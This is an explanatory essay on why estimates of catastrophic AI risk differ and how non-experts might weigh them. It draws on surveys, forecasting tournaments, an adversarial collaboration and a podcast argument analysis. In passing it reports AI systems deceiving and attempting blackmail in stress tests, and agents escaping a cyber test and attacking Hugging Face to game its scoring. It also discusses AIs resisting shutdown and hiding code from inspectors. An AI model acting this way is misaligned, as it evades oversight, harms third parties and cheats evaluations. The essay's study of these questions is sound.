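# How the public and experts judge conflicting estimates of catastrophic AI risk

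## What are the conflicting estimates, and why can the evidence not settle them?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Existential risk is the part involving extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers, company founders and forecasters have published estimates of these risks for several years. A person's stated probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe is informally called their p(doom). The estimates range from almost zero to near certainty. Legislators, journalists and voters have to decide how much to trust them, though most cannot check the arguments behind them.

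Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, are at opposite ends of the range. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) lists LeCun's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI as effectively zero and Yampolskiy's as 99%, with no time period for either. LeCun's position is more a comparison than a calculation, as he has said that an asteroid is more likely to wipe out humanity.

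Other well-known estimates fall in between, and they refer to different things. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, likens the odds of human extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts them at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that this is his personal view of future systems and that he considers the risk from today's models low. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable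 estimate" and said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, prefers a conditional claim to a percentage. He says that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies.

### Surveys, tournaments and panels

Individual quotations reach the public because someone found them striking, whereas surveys at least put one question to many people. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the longest series of surveys, and its methods *FAQ* lists waves in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers to the 2023 wave from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The plainest risk question was how probable it is that further progress in AI will bring about "human extinction or similarly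 permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no date set. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered that version, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, with answers ranging from 0% to 100%. A minority of very high answers pulls the mean far above the median.

AI Impacts asked the question again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. When the group pooled three wordings of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. The median had doubled, but the mean had risen by only about two points. People tend to give round numbers when they guess at probabilities, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small group in the middle changes its answer.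 With 51% of respondents at or above 10%, the new median only just reached that level.

It is hard to know how well these respondents represent the field. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for the 2024 wave and about one in ten replied. Worried researchers may be more likely to respond. In a comment under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calculated that if concerned people were three times as likely to respond as the unconcerned, about 20% of the whole field would give a 10% chance or more, compared with 40% of respondents in the 2023 results. The survey also probably includes too few staff from the leading AI companies, because they publish less than they used to at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. It is unclear which way this skews the results.

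The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to elicit and test predictions, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the design. The tournament brought together specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. Specialists gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe from any cause would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction by then. Superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. For extinction from AI alone, the median AI specialist gave 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. This eightfold gap remained even though the participants had read common background material and debated each other before giving their final answers. Among the superforecasters, the highest answer exceeded the lowest by a factor of many billions.

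The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, it asked them how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median estimates under two assumptions. If AI is still no more than a capable assistant by 2030, the estimates are 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the estimates for the same years are 1%, 5% and 10%.

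A study by MIT researchers produced much higher estimates. It used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, read their peers' reasoning, and revise their ratings. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to cyberattacks. They judged 18 of these risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). The study's paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that each expert rated the likelihood only of risks within their expertise.

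### Conflicts that come from the question

The Delphi study's headline estimate is over 10% by 2030, while the 2026 panel's is between 0.08% and 1%, a difference of a factor of ten to a hundred or more. Most of the gap comes from how they define "catastrophe". The Delphi experts counted a million deaths, losses above US$100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, whereas the panel counted only the death of a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people. The panel also forecast a smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happens, a one in four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15% by 2031, which is close to the Delphi range, though this is a rough calculation because medians do not combine exactly.

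Which group looks more pessimistic can depend on the size of the event. Superforecasters gave the smaller event 70%, more than the experts did, although in 2022 their counterparts had given extinction a far lower probability than the specialists did. A person can expect serious accidents and doubt that any of them will end the species. People's main worries can also differ from the risks they consider most likely to be catastrophic. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their chief concern. As Portfolio notes, this does not contradict the AI Impacts figures, because someone may give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation.

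It is easy to misstate or overlook the period an estimate covers. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly reports Hubinger's estimate as covering "the next decade", which from September 2026 runs to 2036. But the summary at the top says "this decade", which cuts the period to about four years and makes the claim far more extreme. Survey respondents may not pay close attention to dates either. When AI Impacts added a hundred-year limit to its 2023 extinction question, the median stayed at 5%. Perhaps respondents expect anything AI does to humanity to happen within a century, but it is just as possible that they gave the same rough answer to what felt like the same question.

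The conditions attached to an estimate matter as much. Suppose two people accept the panel's medians for 2100, 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and for simplicity treat those as the only possibilities. One thinks rapid progress has a one-in-four chance, so her overall figure is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. The other thinks it has a three-in-four chance and arrives at 8%. They agree on how dangerous AI would be at a given level of ability and disagree only about how fast it will improve. Yudkowsky's conditional allows the same kind of disagreement, since a reader could accept it in full and still have a low p(doom) because they expect that nobody will build such a system.

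Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, made several of these changes at once. They put the AI Impacts question to the audience of a talk at Harvard University, but added the assumption that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention" and replaced the free numerical answer with seven ranges. Before the talk, the median answer among 89 attendees fell in the 40–60% range, against 5% for the researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience had chosen to hear why superhuman AI would kill everyone, which may explain much of the difference. But the added assumption also rules out rescue by regulators, and the ranges hide differences among low estimates. The lowest range is "under 5%", so someone who puts the risk at one in a million gives the same answer as someone who puts it at 4%, and both are averaged in as 2.5%.

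Answer format can have a far larger effect than that. In a side experiment to the 2022 tournament, members of the public who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction from all causes by 2100. Those who answered in odds, after seeing examples of very rare events, gave less than one in ten million. Researchers' answers vary less with format, but they still vary. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the extinction question drew a median of 10% when it named human inability to control AI as the cause, and half that when it allowed any cause. The narrower event cannot be the more probable one. Another format asked researchers to spread 100 points over five outcomes of machines that outperform people at every task. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* shows that "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" received a median of 5% but a mean of only 9%, so very high answers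 became rarer when researchers had to divide the points among several outcomes. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes figures showing that the share of researchers who answered around 10% or above ranged from 38% to 51.4% across these formats.

Researchers' forecasts of timing varied widely with the question. In the 2024 wave, they gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked when machines could automate every occupation. AI Impacts has no settled explanation for the 56-year gap. Definitions may account for part of it, but a gap that large between two nearly equivalent questions suggests that many respondents had no worked-out forecast and formed one when asked.

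Much of the public disagreement over numbers arises because people are answering different questions, but much of it remains even when the question is the same. Researchers who read identical AI Impacts wording in 2023 gave answers ranging from 0% to 100%, and the specialists and superforecasters of 2022 disagreed about the same event by the same date.

### Why observation leaves so much open

All of these percentages are degrees of belief. An insurer who gives a driver a 4% chance of an accident this year bases that number on the records of thousands of earlier drivers, but there are no such records of civilisations that built advanced AI. A researcher who says 10% is reporting how strongly she expects the outcome, about as strongly as she would expect to draw the only red ball from a bag of ten.

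Such a belief can still be better or worse founded, because probability theory constrains how it should change. The rule is Bayesian updating, which revises a belief by how much likelier the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. That comparison has a name, the likelihood ratio: the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. With the belief written as odds, the rule is one multiplication:

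new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Someone who thinks AI catastrophe has a 1% chance holds odds of 1 to 99. Evidence that is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't moves her to 2 to 99, or about 2%. The same evidence moves someone who starts at 50% to odds of 2 to 1, or about 67%. Both have reasoned correctly, but their estimates are still far apart. To bring the first person up to 50%, the evidence would have to be 99 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and there is no evidence so far that both camps would consider nearly that strong.

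An estimate could be based on the track record of something similar to AI, but people disagree about what is similar. Past technologies, none of which has ended humanity, suggest a very small risk, while cases in which a more capable species displaced a less capable one suggest a large one. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found one cluster that regards AI as a tool like other software and another that thinks of future systems as closer to a new species. Collecting more opinions does not supply the missing track record either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports asking 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The models' 10% figure agrees with the median researcher's, but this is weak confirmation because the models learned from human writing, much of it by the people who disagree.

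Experts also disagree about the mechanisms. Engineers can estimate the chance that a new bridge will fall without waiting for it to fall, because they agree on how bridges fail. AI experts have no such shared theory. In Field's sample, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, 37% that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Only about a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, these questions are steps in the argument for catastrophe, and trained people disagree on each one.

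Tests on existing systems provide evidence about those steps, but only weak evidence about the conclusion. Anthropic's researchers have seen models deceive in stress tests and attempt blackmail in simulated settings. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated cyber test and attacked the company Hugging Face. Outside investigators found that some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to get around it, as SMARTmania recounts. Anyone who had said that such agents could not escape their restraints has to revise that belief sharply. How much the attack should change estimates of extinction is much less clear. A pessimist sees early, weak systems doing what he predicted later, strong ones would do, while an optimist answers that faulty software often breaks rules in testing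 and that engineers learn from the failure before the stakes rise. If both would have predicted something like this, the likelihood ratio for catastrophe is close to 1 and neither needs to change their estimate much.

Faster progress is better evidence, but it also has limits. Kestin and Soares point out that AI reached the standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters predicted. Surprises like that make rapid progress more credible. But the median expert on the 2026 panel put the risk by 2100 only five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, so knowing the speed of progress for certain would still leave most of the gap between LeCun's and Yampolskiy's estimates.

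Humanity's survival so far also tells us little about the risk. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe before 2100, and that if one is coming, there was a 1-in-50 chance it would have happened by now. The probability of surviving to date is then 98% if a catastrophe is coming and 100% if it isn't, so her estimate should fall from 10% to about 9.8%. Almost everyone who fears a catastrophe expects it from systems more capable than today's, so they all expected to survive this far. Extinction adds another difficulty, because only survivors can check whether it has happened.

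Because the evidence is so thin, other things can influence what people believe. People may form beliefs about risk by weighing evidence and argument, well or badly, or they may adopt beliefs that fit the values of their groups, a tendency that psychologists and legal scholars call cultural cognition. Someone who relies on evidence would give the Hugging Face attack the same weight whichever side it favoured, while someone who follows group values would treat it as important if it suited the group and otherwise as a curiosity. Two people could reach an estimate of 10% in these different ways, so we cannot tell from the estimate which one someone used, and most real beliefs are probably a mixture. Field sees the online debate turning tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as terms of abuse, which is at least a sign that there are groups for people to be loyal to.

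### Are the numbers fit for use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, concluded in a 2024 essay that governments should not rely on such estimates. They considered whether a probability could be justified by induction, deduction or subjective judgement. Induction needs a class of similar past events, and there is none. Deduction needs an accepted theory of how the event would come about, like the one astronomers have for asteroid impacts, and there is none of those either. That leaves subjective judgement, and in their view a percentage makes a guess look more precise than it is.

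Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions does not validate an estimate of AI risk, because ordinary scoring barely registers mistakes about rare events. This is true of the Brier score, a common measure that squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event never happens, a forecaster who said 1% loses 0.0001 points and one who said one in a million loses almost nothing, so both look excellent even though their forecasts differ by a factor of ten thousand. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state which restricts its citizens owes them reasons they could accept, and that a contested guess is not such a reason.

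The best reply is that people who decline to give a number still have to judge the risk. A government that leaves AI development alone is acting as though the risk were too low to justify interfering. Critics cannot examine this implicit estimate because it is not written down. An estimate can also be useful without being precise. According to IDM, many risk management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. A regulator who would act at 1% does not need to know whether the true figure is 3% or 10%. Hinton reasons in much the same way when he says that nobody can estimate the risk and that people should obviously be cautious.

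This reply works well against anyone who would treat an unknown risk as no risk. Narayanan and Kapoor do not recommend that; they favour policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the danger. The reply gives less support to any particular percentage. Informed estimates lie on both sides of 1%, and of almost any other threshold a regulator might choose, so the regulator still has to decide whom to believe. How much that decision matters depends on the policy's cost. Requiring companies to report serious incidents costs little and is defensible even at a very low probability of disaster. A long halt to AI development would cost a great deal, and the case for it depends heavily on whether the true probability is closer to LeCun's estimate or Yampolskiy's.

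## Why do experts reach different estimates from the same evidence?

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues note in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that the specialists and superforecasters of the 2022 tournament were still far apart after four months of debate, although both groups had incentives to share their best arguments. Some readers blamed the format, in which AI was one topic among many, and doubted that the specialists included people who could argue well for AI risk. If they were right, a smaller group with more time and better advocates should have come closer to agreement.

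*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. In this kind of project, opponents have to state each other's views fairly and work out what evidence would change their minds. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, suggested some of the concerned participants.

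Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a private forum, and met someone from the other camp on a video call every two weeks. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's population below a million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

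The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Final estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned, so the two ranges almost met. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4, so much of even this small convergence was due to the news.

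Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap. In a closing survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and these lists largely matched the other side's own. The sceptics could explain instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding destruction, and the concerned could explain why killing every human would be hard. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and people can summarise an argument without finding it persuasive. The recruitment also made agreement less likely, because the sceptics had already heard a case for AI risk in the tournament and put the risk below 1%.

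Each side also thought the other's scenario required too many things to happen together. Sceptics said that extinction requires a long series of failures, while concerned participants said that survival requires a long series of successes. A made-up example shows how much the framing can matter. If extinction needs five independent failures, each with a 25% chance, its probability is about 0.1%. If survival needs five independent successes, each with a 95% chance, its probability is about 77%, which leaves a 23% risk of extinction. These two risks are close to the groups' initial medians. Neither set of inputs looks extreme, and the evidence doesn't determine which way to set up the problem.

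### What would change their minds

A crux is a question whose answer would change a disputant's estimate. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, most of them due to be settled by 2030, and forecast the 33 most promising. For each one, participants gave the probability that the event in question would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The organisers calculated the probability of catastrophe if it didn't.

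These numbers have to fit together, because a present estimate is the weighted average of the estimates a person might hold later. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who starts at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens she drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't she rises to 29.7%:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

That would be a fairly good crux by the project's standards. The same arithmetic limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a one-in-ten chance of later raising it to 1%, because a one-in-ten chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%.

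One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theory, while several more years without one would reassure the concerned. But learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48 on average, or by about 5%. Several surprises together might narrow it further, but the organisers didn't ask about combinations.

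The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is relevant to this crux but doesn't settle it, because the question also requires an AI to copy itself, obtain resources and resist shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues had also foreseen that if an AI did resist shutdown, people who already thought AI dangerous would imagine a serious case, while those who didn't would suspect that it had met the criteria only on a technicality.

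Progress in many AI abilities made for weak cruxes, though it takes up much of the public debate. In the 2022 tournament, for example, specialists expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The superforecasters were further off, but a participant who never thought mathematical ability mattered much to extinction risk had little reason to change her estimate of that risk.

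The wider record doesn't favour either group's estimate of extinction from AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had resolved, and specialists and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. Both had clearly beaten educated members of the public, but both had underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. The two groups had often agreed about near-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction, and where their forecasts matched, the outcomes can't show which group has the better view of 2100. Superforecasters also earned their reputation on questions with much shorter time horizons. In one large competition that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question stayed open for 214 days.

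### Slow change and long horizons

The groups' estimates were much closer when they looked a thousand years ahead. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance, and the median sceptic 30%, that AI would by then have caused at least one of several very bad outcomes. These included human extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

This question allowed more time and also counted milder disasters. The extra time probably mattered a great deal, because a broader definition alone left the two groups far apart. When they forecast an AI disaster that kills more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the sceptics' median was 1% and the other group's was 32%. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the centuries, a little over 2% would fall before 2100. That is more than they gave to either of the disasters they forecast for this century,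 so they must expect much of the danger to arrive later or to take a milder form.

Sceptics and the concerned gave similar chances, 90% and 88%, that by 2100 AI will outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned gave a median date of 2045 for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics gave 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities before it could do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

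The sceptics and the concerned reached these dates from different starting points. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned began with cases of more capable species displacing others, such as the large mammals that died out after humans spread across the continents. The concerned were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for forecasting. Two people who differ in this way can read the same paper and disagree about how strong its evidence is.

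### Where the arguments part

Bringing opponents together for two months is expensive, and what they say in a study may differ from what the public hears. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined public arguments instead. They used interviews from April 2018 to March 2026 on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests often talk for two or three hours. Two language models separately broke each guest's remarks on AI into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third model produced the final version. Two doctoral students then checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

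Koçak and colleagues sort premises into five types. For existential risk, they compared how often each type appeared in the arguments with how often it was a root of disagreement, meaning a point of disagreement that doesn't depend on another. The figures below for definitional premises are the remainder after subtracting the other four types.

| Type of premise | Example from the podcast, paraphrased | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
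|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | No complex software has stayed free of bugs indefinitely | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Causal | Gradual development lets engineers add safeguards as they go | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Evaluative | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Definitional | Controlling superintelligence for ever is like building a perpetual safety machine | about 5% | about 4% |

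These shares come from 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except those from the same speaker, and had the models judge whether one person could hold both. The models judged 82.0% of the 9,182 pairs incompatible. The figure was 36.9% for AI's effect on jobs and 25.7% for its effect on human relationships, where opponents were more often talking about different things.

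Causal claims and forecasts made up two thirds of the root disagreements but only about two fifths of the premises. Far fewer disagreements were about current and historical facts than their share of the arguments would predict. The speakers mostly agree on what AI is now but disagree about how it will develop and what the consequences will be.

LeCun and Yampolskiy are one example of this. LeCun concludes that people overstate the catastrophic risks and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. He expects engineers to build systems about as smart as a cat first and to add safeguards at each stage. He also expects many developers to be building AI at the same time, so people can use good systems against any that go rogue. He compares making AI safe to making turbojets safe, which engineers did by refining designs over decades, without first discovering a general principle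 of safety.

Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Because an existential failure leaves no second chance, a guarantee would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more, while it rewrites itself and deals with malicious people. Formal verification, which checks software by mathematical proof, can approach certainty but never reach it. A system that modifies itself could also store parts of its code elsewhere, where inspectors wouldn't see them.

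The models found seven clashes between these arguments and traced them to three underlying questions. The first is a forecasting question about whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. Four of the other clashes depend on it, including the one between the turbojet and the perpetual safety machine. The second is the causal question of whether good AI systems could contain a rogue one before the damage became irreversible. The third, which the models labelled factual, is whether the long history of countermeasures to new technologies applies to AI.

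That last label is doubtful. LeCun could agree that extinction allows no second attempt, and Yampolskiy could agree that countermeasures followed earlier inventions. They disagree about whether AI is comparable to those inventions, and more historical research would not settle that. It is also doubtful that their conclusions contradict each other. Someone could believe both that AI risk is manageable and that nobody can guarantee safety forever, as most people believe about aircraft. If the models counted many pairs like this one as contradictions, 82% is too high.

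The comparison with aircraft also suggests that LeCun and Yampolskiy may differ partly in their values. They seem to demand very different amounts of assurance before building something dangerous, and how much to demand is partly a question of values. Koçak and colleagues read the dispute as one about the technology, noting that both men treat human extinction as unacceptable. But speakers often leave value judgements unstated, and the models had to infer 42.5% of the evaluative premises in the podcast from the rest of the argument. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method does recover unstated values, and that the 2023 adversarial collaboration, which gave participants two months to uncover hidden values, also traced the disagreement mainly to causes and forecasts.

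Disagreements about standards of evidence are even harder to classify. On the podcast, the investor Marc Andreessen dismisses arguments for existential risk because they offer no testable hypothesis, and calls them closer to religion than to science. He is objecting to what counts as a reason to believe something. Koçak and colleagues classify such disputes as "evaluative" and acknowledge that their scheme has no separate category for them. So the small evaluative share shows mainly that few guests disagree about whether extinction would be bad. It is a weaker guide to how much proof each side wants, which was an important difference between the groups in 2023.

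Across all the AI topics on the podcast, pessimistic conclusions rested on only slightly more premises than optimistic ones, averaging 5.85 against 5.47, although sceptics who distrust long theoretical arguments might expect pessimists to rely on them more. LeCun's optimistic case uses fifteen premises and Yampolskiy's pessimistic case uses eight. The structure may matter more than the length, because LeCun reaches his conclusion by three parallel routes, so one can fail without undermining the others, while Yampolskiy offers a single connected argument.

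### Knowledge, employers and self-selection

Experts may also differ in what they have read. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. He asked them what they believed and how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research. Their beliefs formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a tool, and also tended to think that others overstate catastrophic risks and that anyone can turn off a misbehaving AI. People in the second, which Field calls the "uncontrollable agent" view, tended to expect that advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself and to believe that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

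Many respondents knew little of the AI safety literature. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 58% said the same of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field infers that some respondents are sceptical because they don't know the research, rather than because they disagree with it.

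The link may run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to seek out these ideas. It is also modest. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Those most worried about AI also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, including a summary of the case for concern by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a control article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the data were too weak to show a real effect. Reading a short text is also a weak test of what proper study would do. The 2023 collaboration is a better test. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, learned the concepts, and ended at 0.12%, so unfamiliarity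 can't explain their low estimate.

Employers may also influence experts' estimates. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, Field's academics averaged 3.27 and his industry respondents 3.57. We would expect this if companies shaped their employees' views, but the survey had fewer than twenty people from industry, so the difference could easily be chance. The industry group also disagreed most strongly with the claim that safety work slows progress and wastes time. Koçak and colleagues have more data and find that podcast guests from industry are less likely to reach pessimistic conclusions, even after allowing for topic. But guests speaking in public may be protecting their companies, and people who think AI is safe may be more willing to build it. Hubinger and Nanda both work for leading AI companies and give high estimates, so an employer doesn't determine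 an employee's view.

Safety researchers differed much more from everyone else. They averaged 1.57 on the same question, and 1.29 on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, where academics averaged 2.93. But every average Field reports for them is consistent with a group of only seven people, and he recruited most of his safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship. Someone who thought the danger imaginary would be unlikely to apply. Studying the problem may have shaped their views, or their views may have led them to study it, and a survey taken at one time can't show which. Following the same people as they entered or left the field would help, as would asking experts about their politics. Field sorted his experts by job, and Koçak and colleagues looked at profession, gender and date, so neither study can show whether experts' estimates follow their political views.

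Experts' estimates probably also depend on what their peers think. For both groups in the 2023 collaboration, one highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly sensible, since trusted peers who change their minds have probably learned something, but they could not rule out that some participants would just follow their friends. In either case, members of the same circle don't reach their estimates independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent experts.

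## How should someone who cannot check the arguments weigh disagreeing experts?

A legislator who hears one expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another put it at 20% usually can't check either argument. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-experts problem. His novice has no opinions of her own on the subject, or doesn't trust them enough to judge between the experts, so she can't start from her own beliefs about the field as scientists can when they assess one another. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind, but Goldman argues that the novice can have her own reasons to think one expert's case is better than the other's, even though she may never share an expert's reasons.

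Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson could use to weigh disagreeing experts: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the disagreeing experts, those experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

### Arguments and track records

A novice can follow much of the argument over AI risk but can't check it. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice can't establish its truth from her own knowledge, even if she understands every word. "Superintelligence will emerge gradually" is esoteric in this sense. The novice can still watch how the experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves objections unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, polished replies are an unreliable sign of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without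 knowing much.

On AI risk, this test rarely distinguishes the two sides. In the 2023 collaboration, each side knew the other's best arguments and still had replies to them. The written debate is more lopsided. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that critics of the focus on existential risk get plenty of media coverage, but hardly any scholarly publications develop their position systematically. This shortage doesn't show a novice that the critics have no good reply, because researchers who think a question is misguided have little reason to write papers about it.

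Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can't yet check an astronomer's forecast of an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to. Someone who repeatedly gets such forecasts right must know something that others don't. Once novices have identified some experts this way, they can also put some trust in the people those experts train or recommend.

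No one can build a track record on extinction forecasts in time to guide decisions about AI. A novice can use records of short-range forecasts to help decide whom to believe about next year's AI systems, though in the 2022 tournament neither specialists nor superforecasters had the better short-range record overall. Those records are much less useful for judging forecasts about 2100.

### Who counts as an expert?

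Credentials don't settle the matter either, because LeCun and Hinton have both won major scientific prizes and their estimates are far apart. Yampolskiy argues in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that many sceptics have the wrong expertise, because knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to make it safe. He compares them to a cement specialist, who needn't know where a building's emergency exits should go. Field's survey gives this some support, since most of his respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence.

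Credentials in AI safety have a different weakness, which is that people who think the danger is imaginary rarely earn them. Goldman treats qualifications as a form of agreement, because established experts certify newcomers who have learned the field's methods and accept its basic claims. The choice of panel therefore partly determines the answer. A panel of safety researchers will mostly agree that the danger is real, while a panel of machine-learning engineers will include many people who have never studied the question.

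Goldman distinguishes a strong and a weak sense of "expert." An expert in the strong sense has many true beliefs about the main questions in a field and can use them to answer new ones. Nobody can yet tell who meets that standard on AI catastrophe. An expert in the weak sense knows the existing evidence and what leading researchers think of it. The superforecasters in the 2023 collaboration probably meet this standard, while a prominent engineer who has never read the safety literature doesn't. Choosing panelists by the weak standard would improve most panels, but it wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because well-informed people hold both views.

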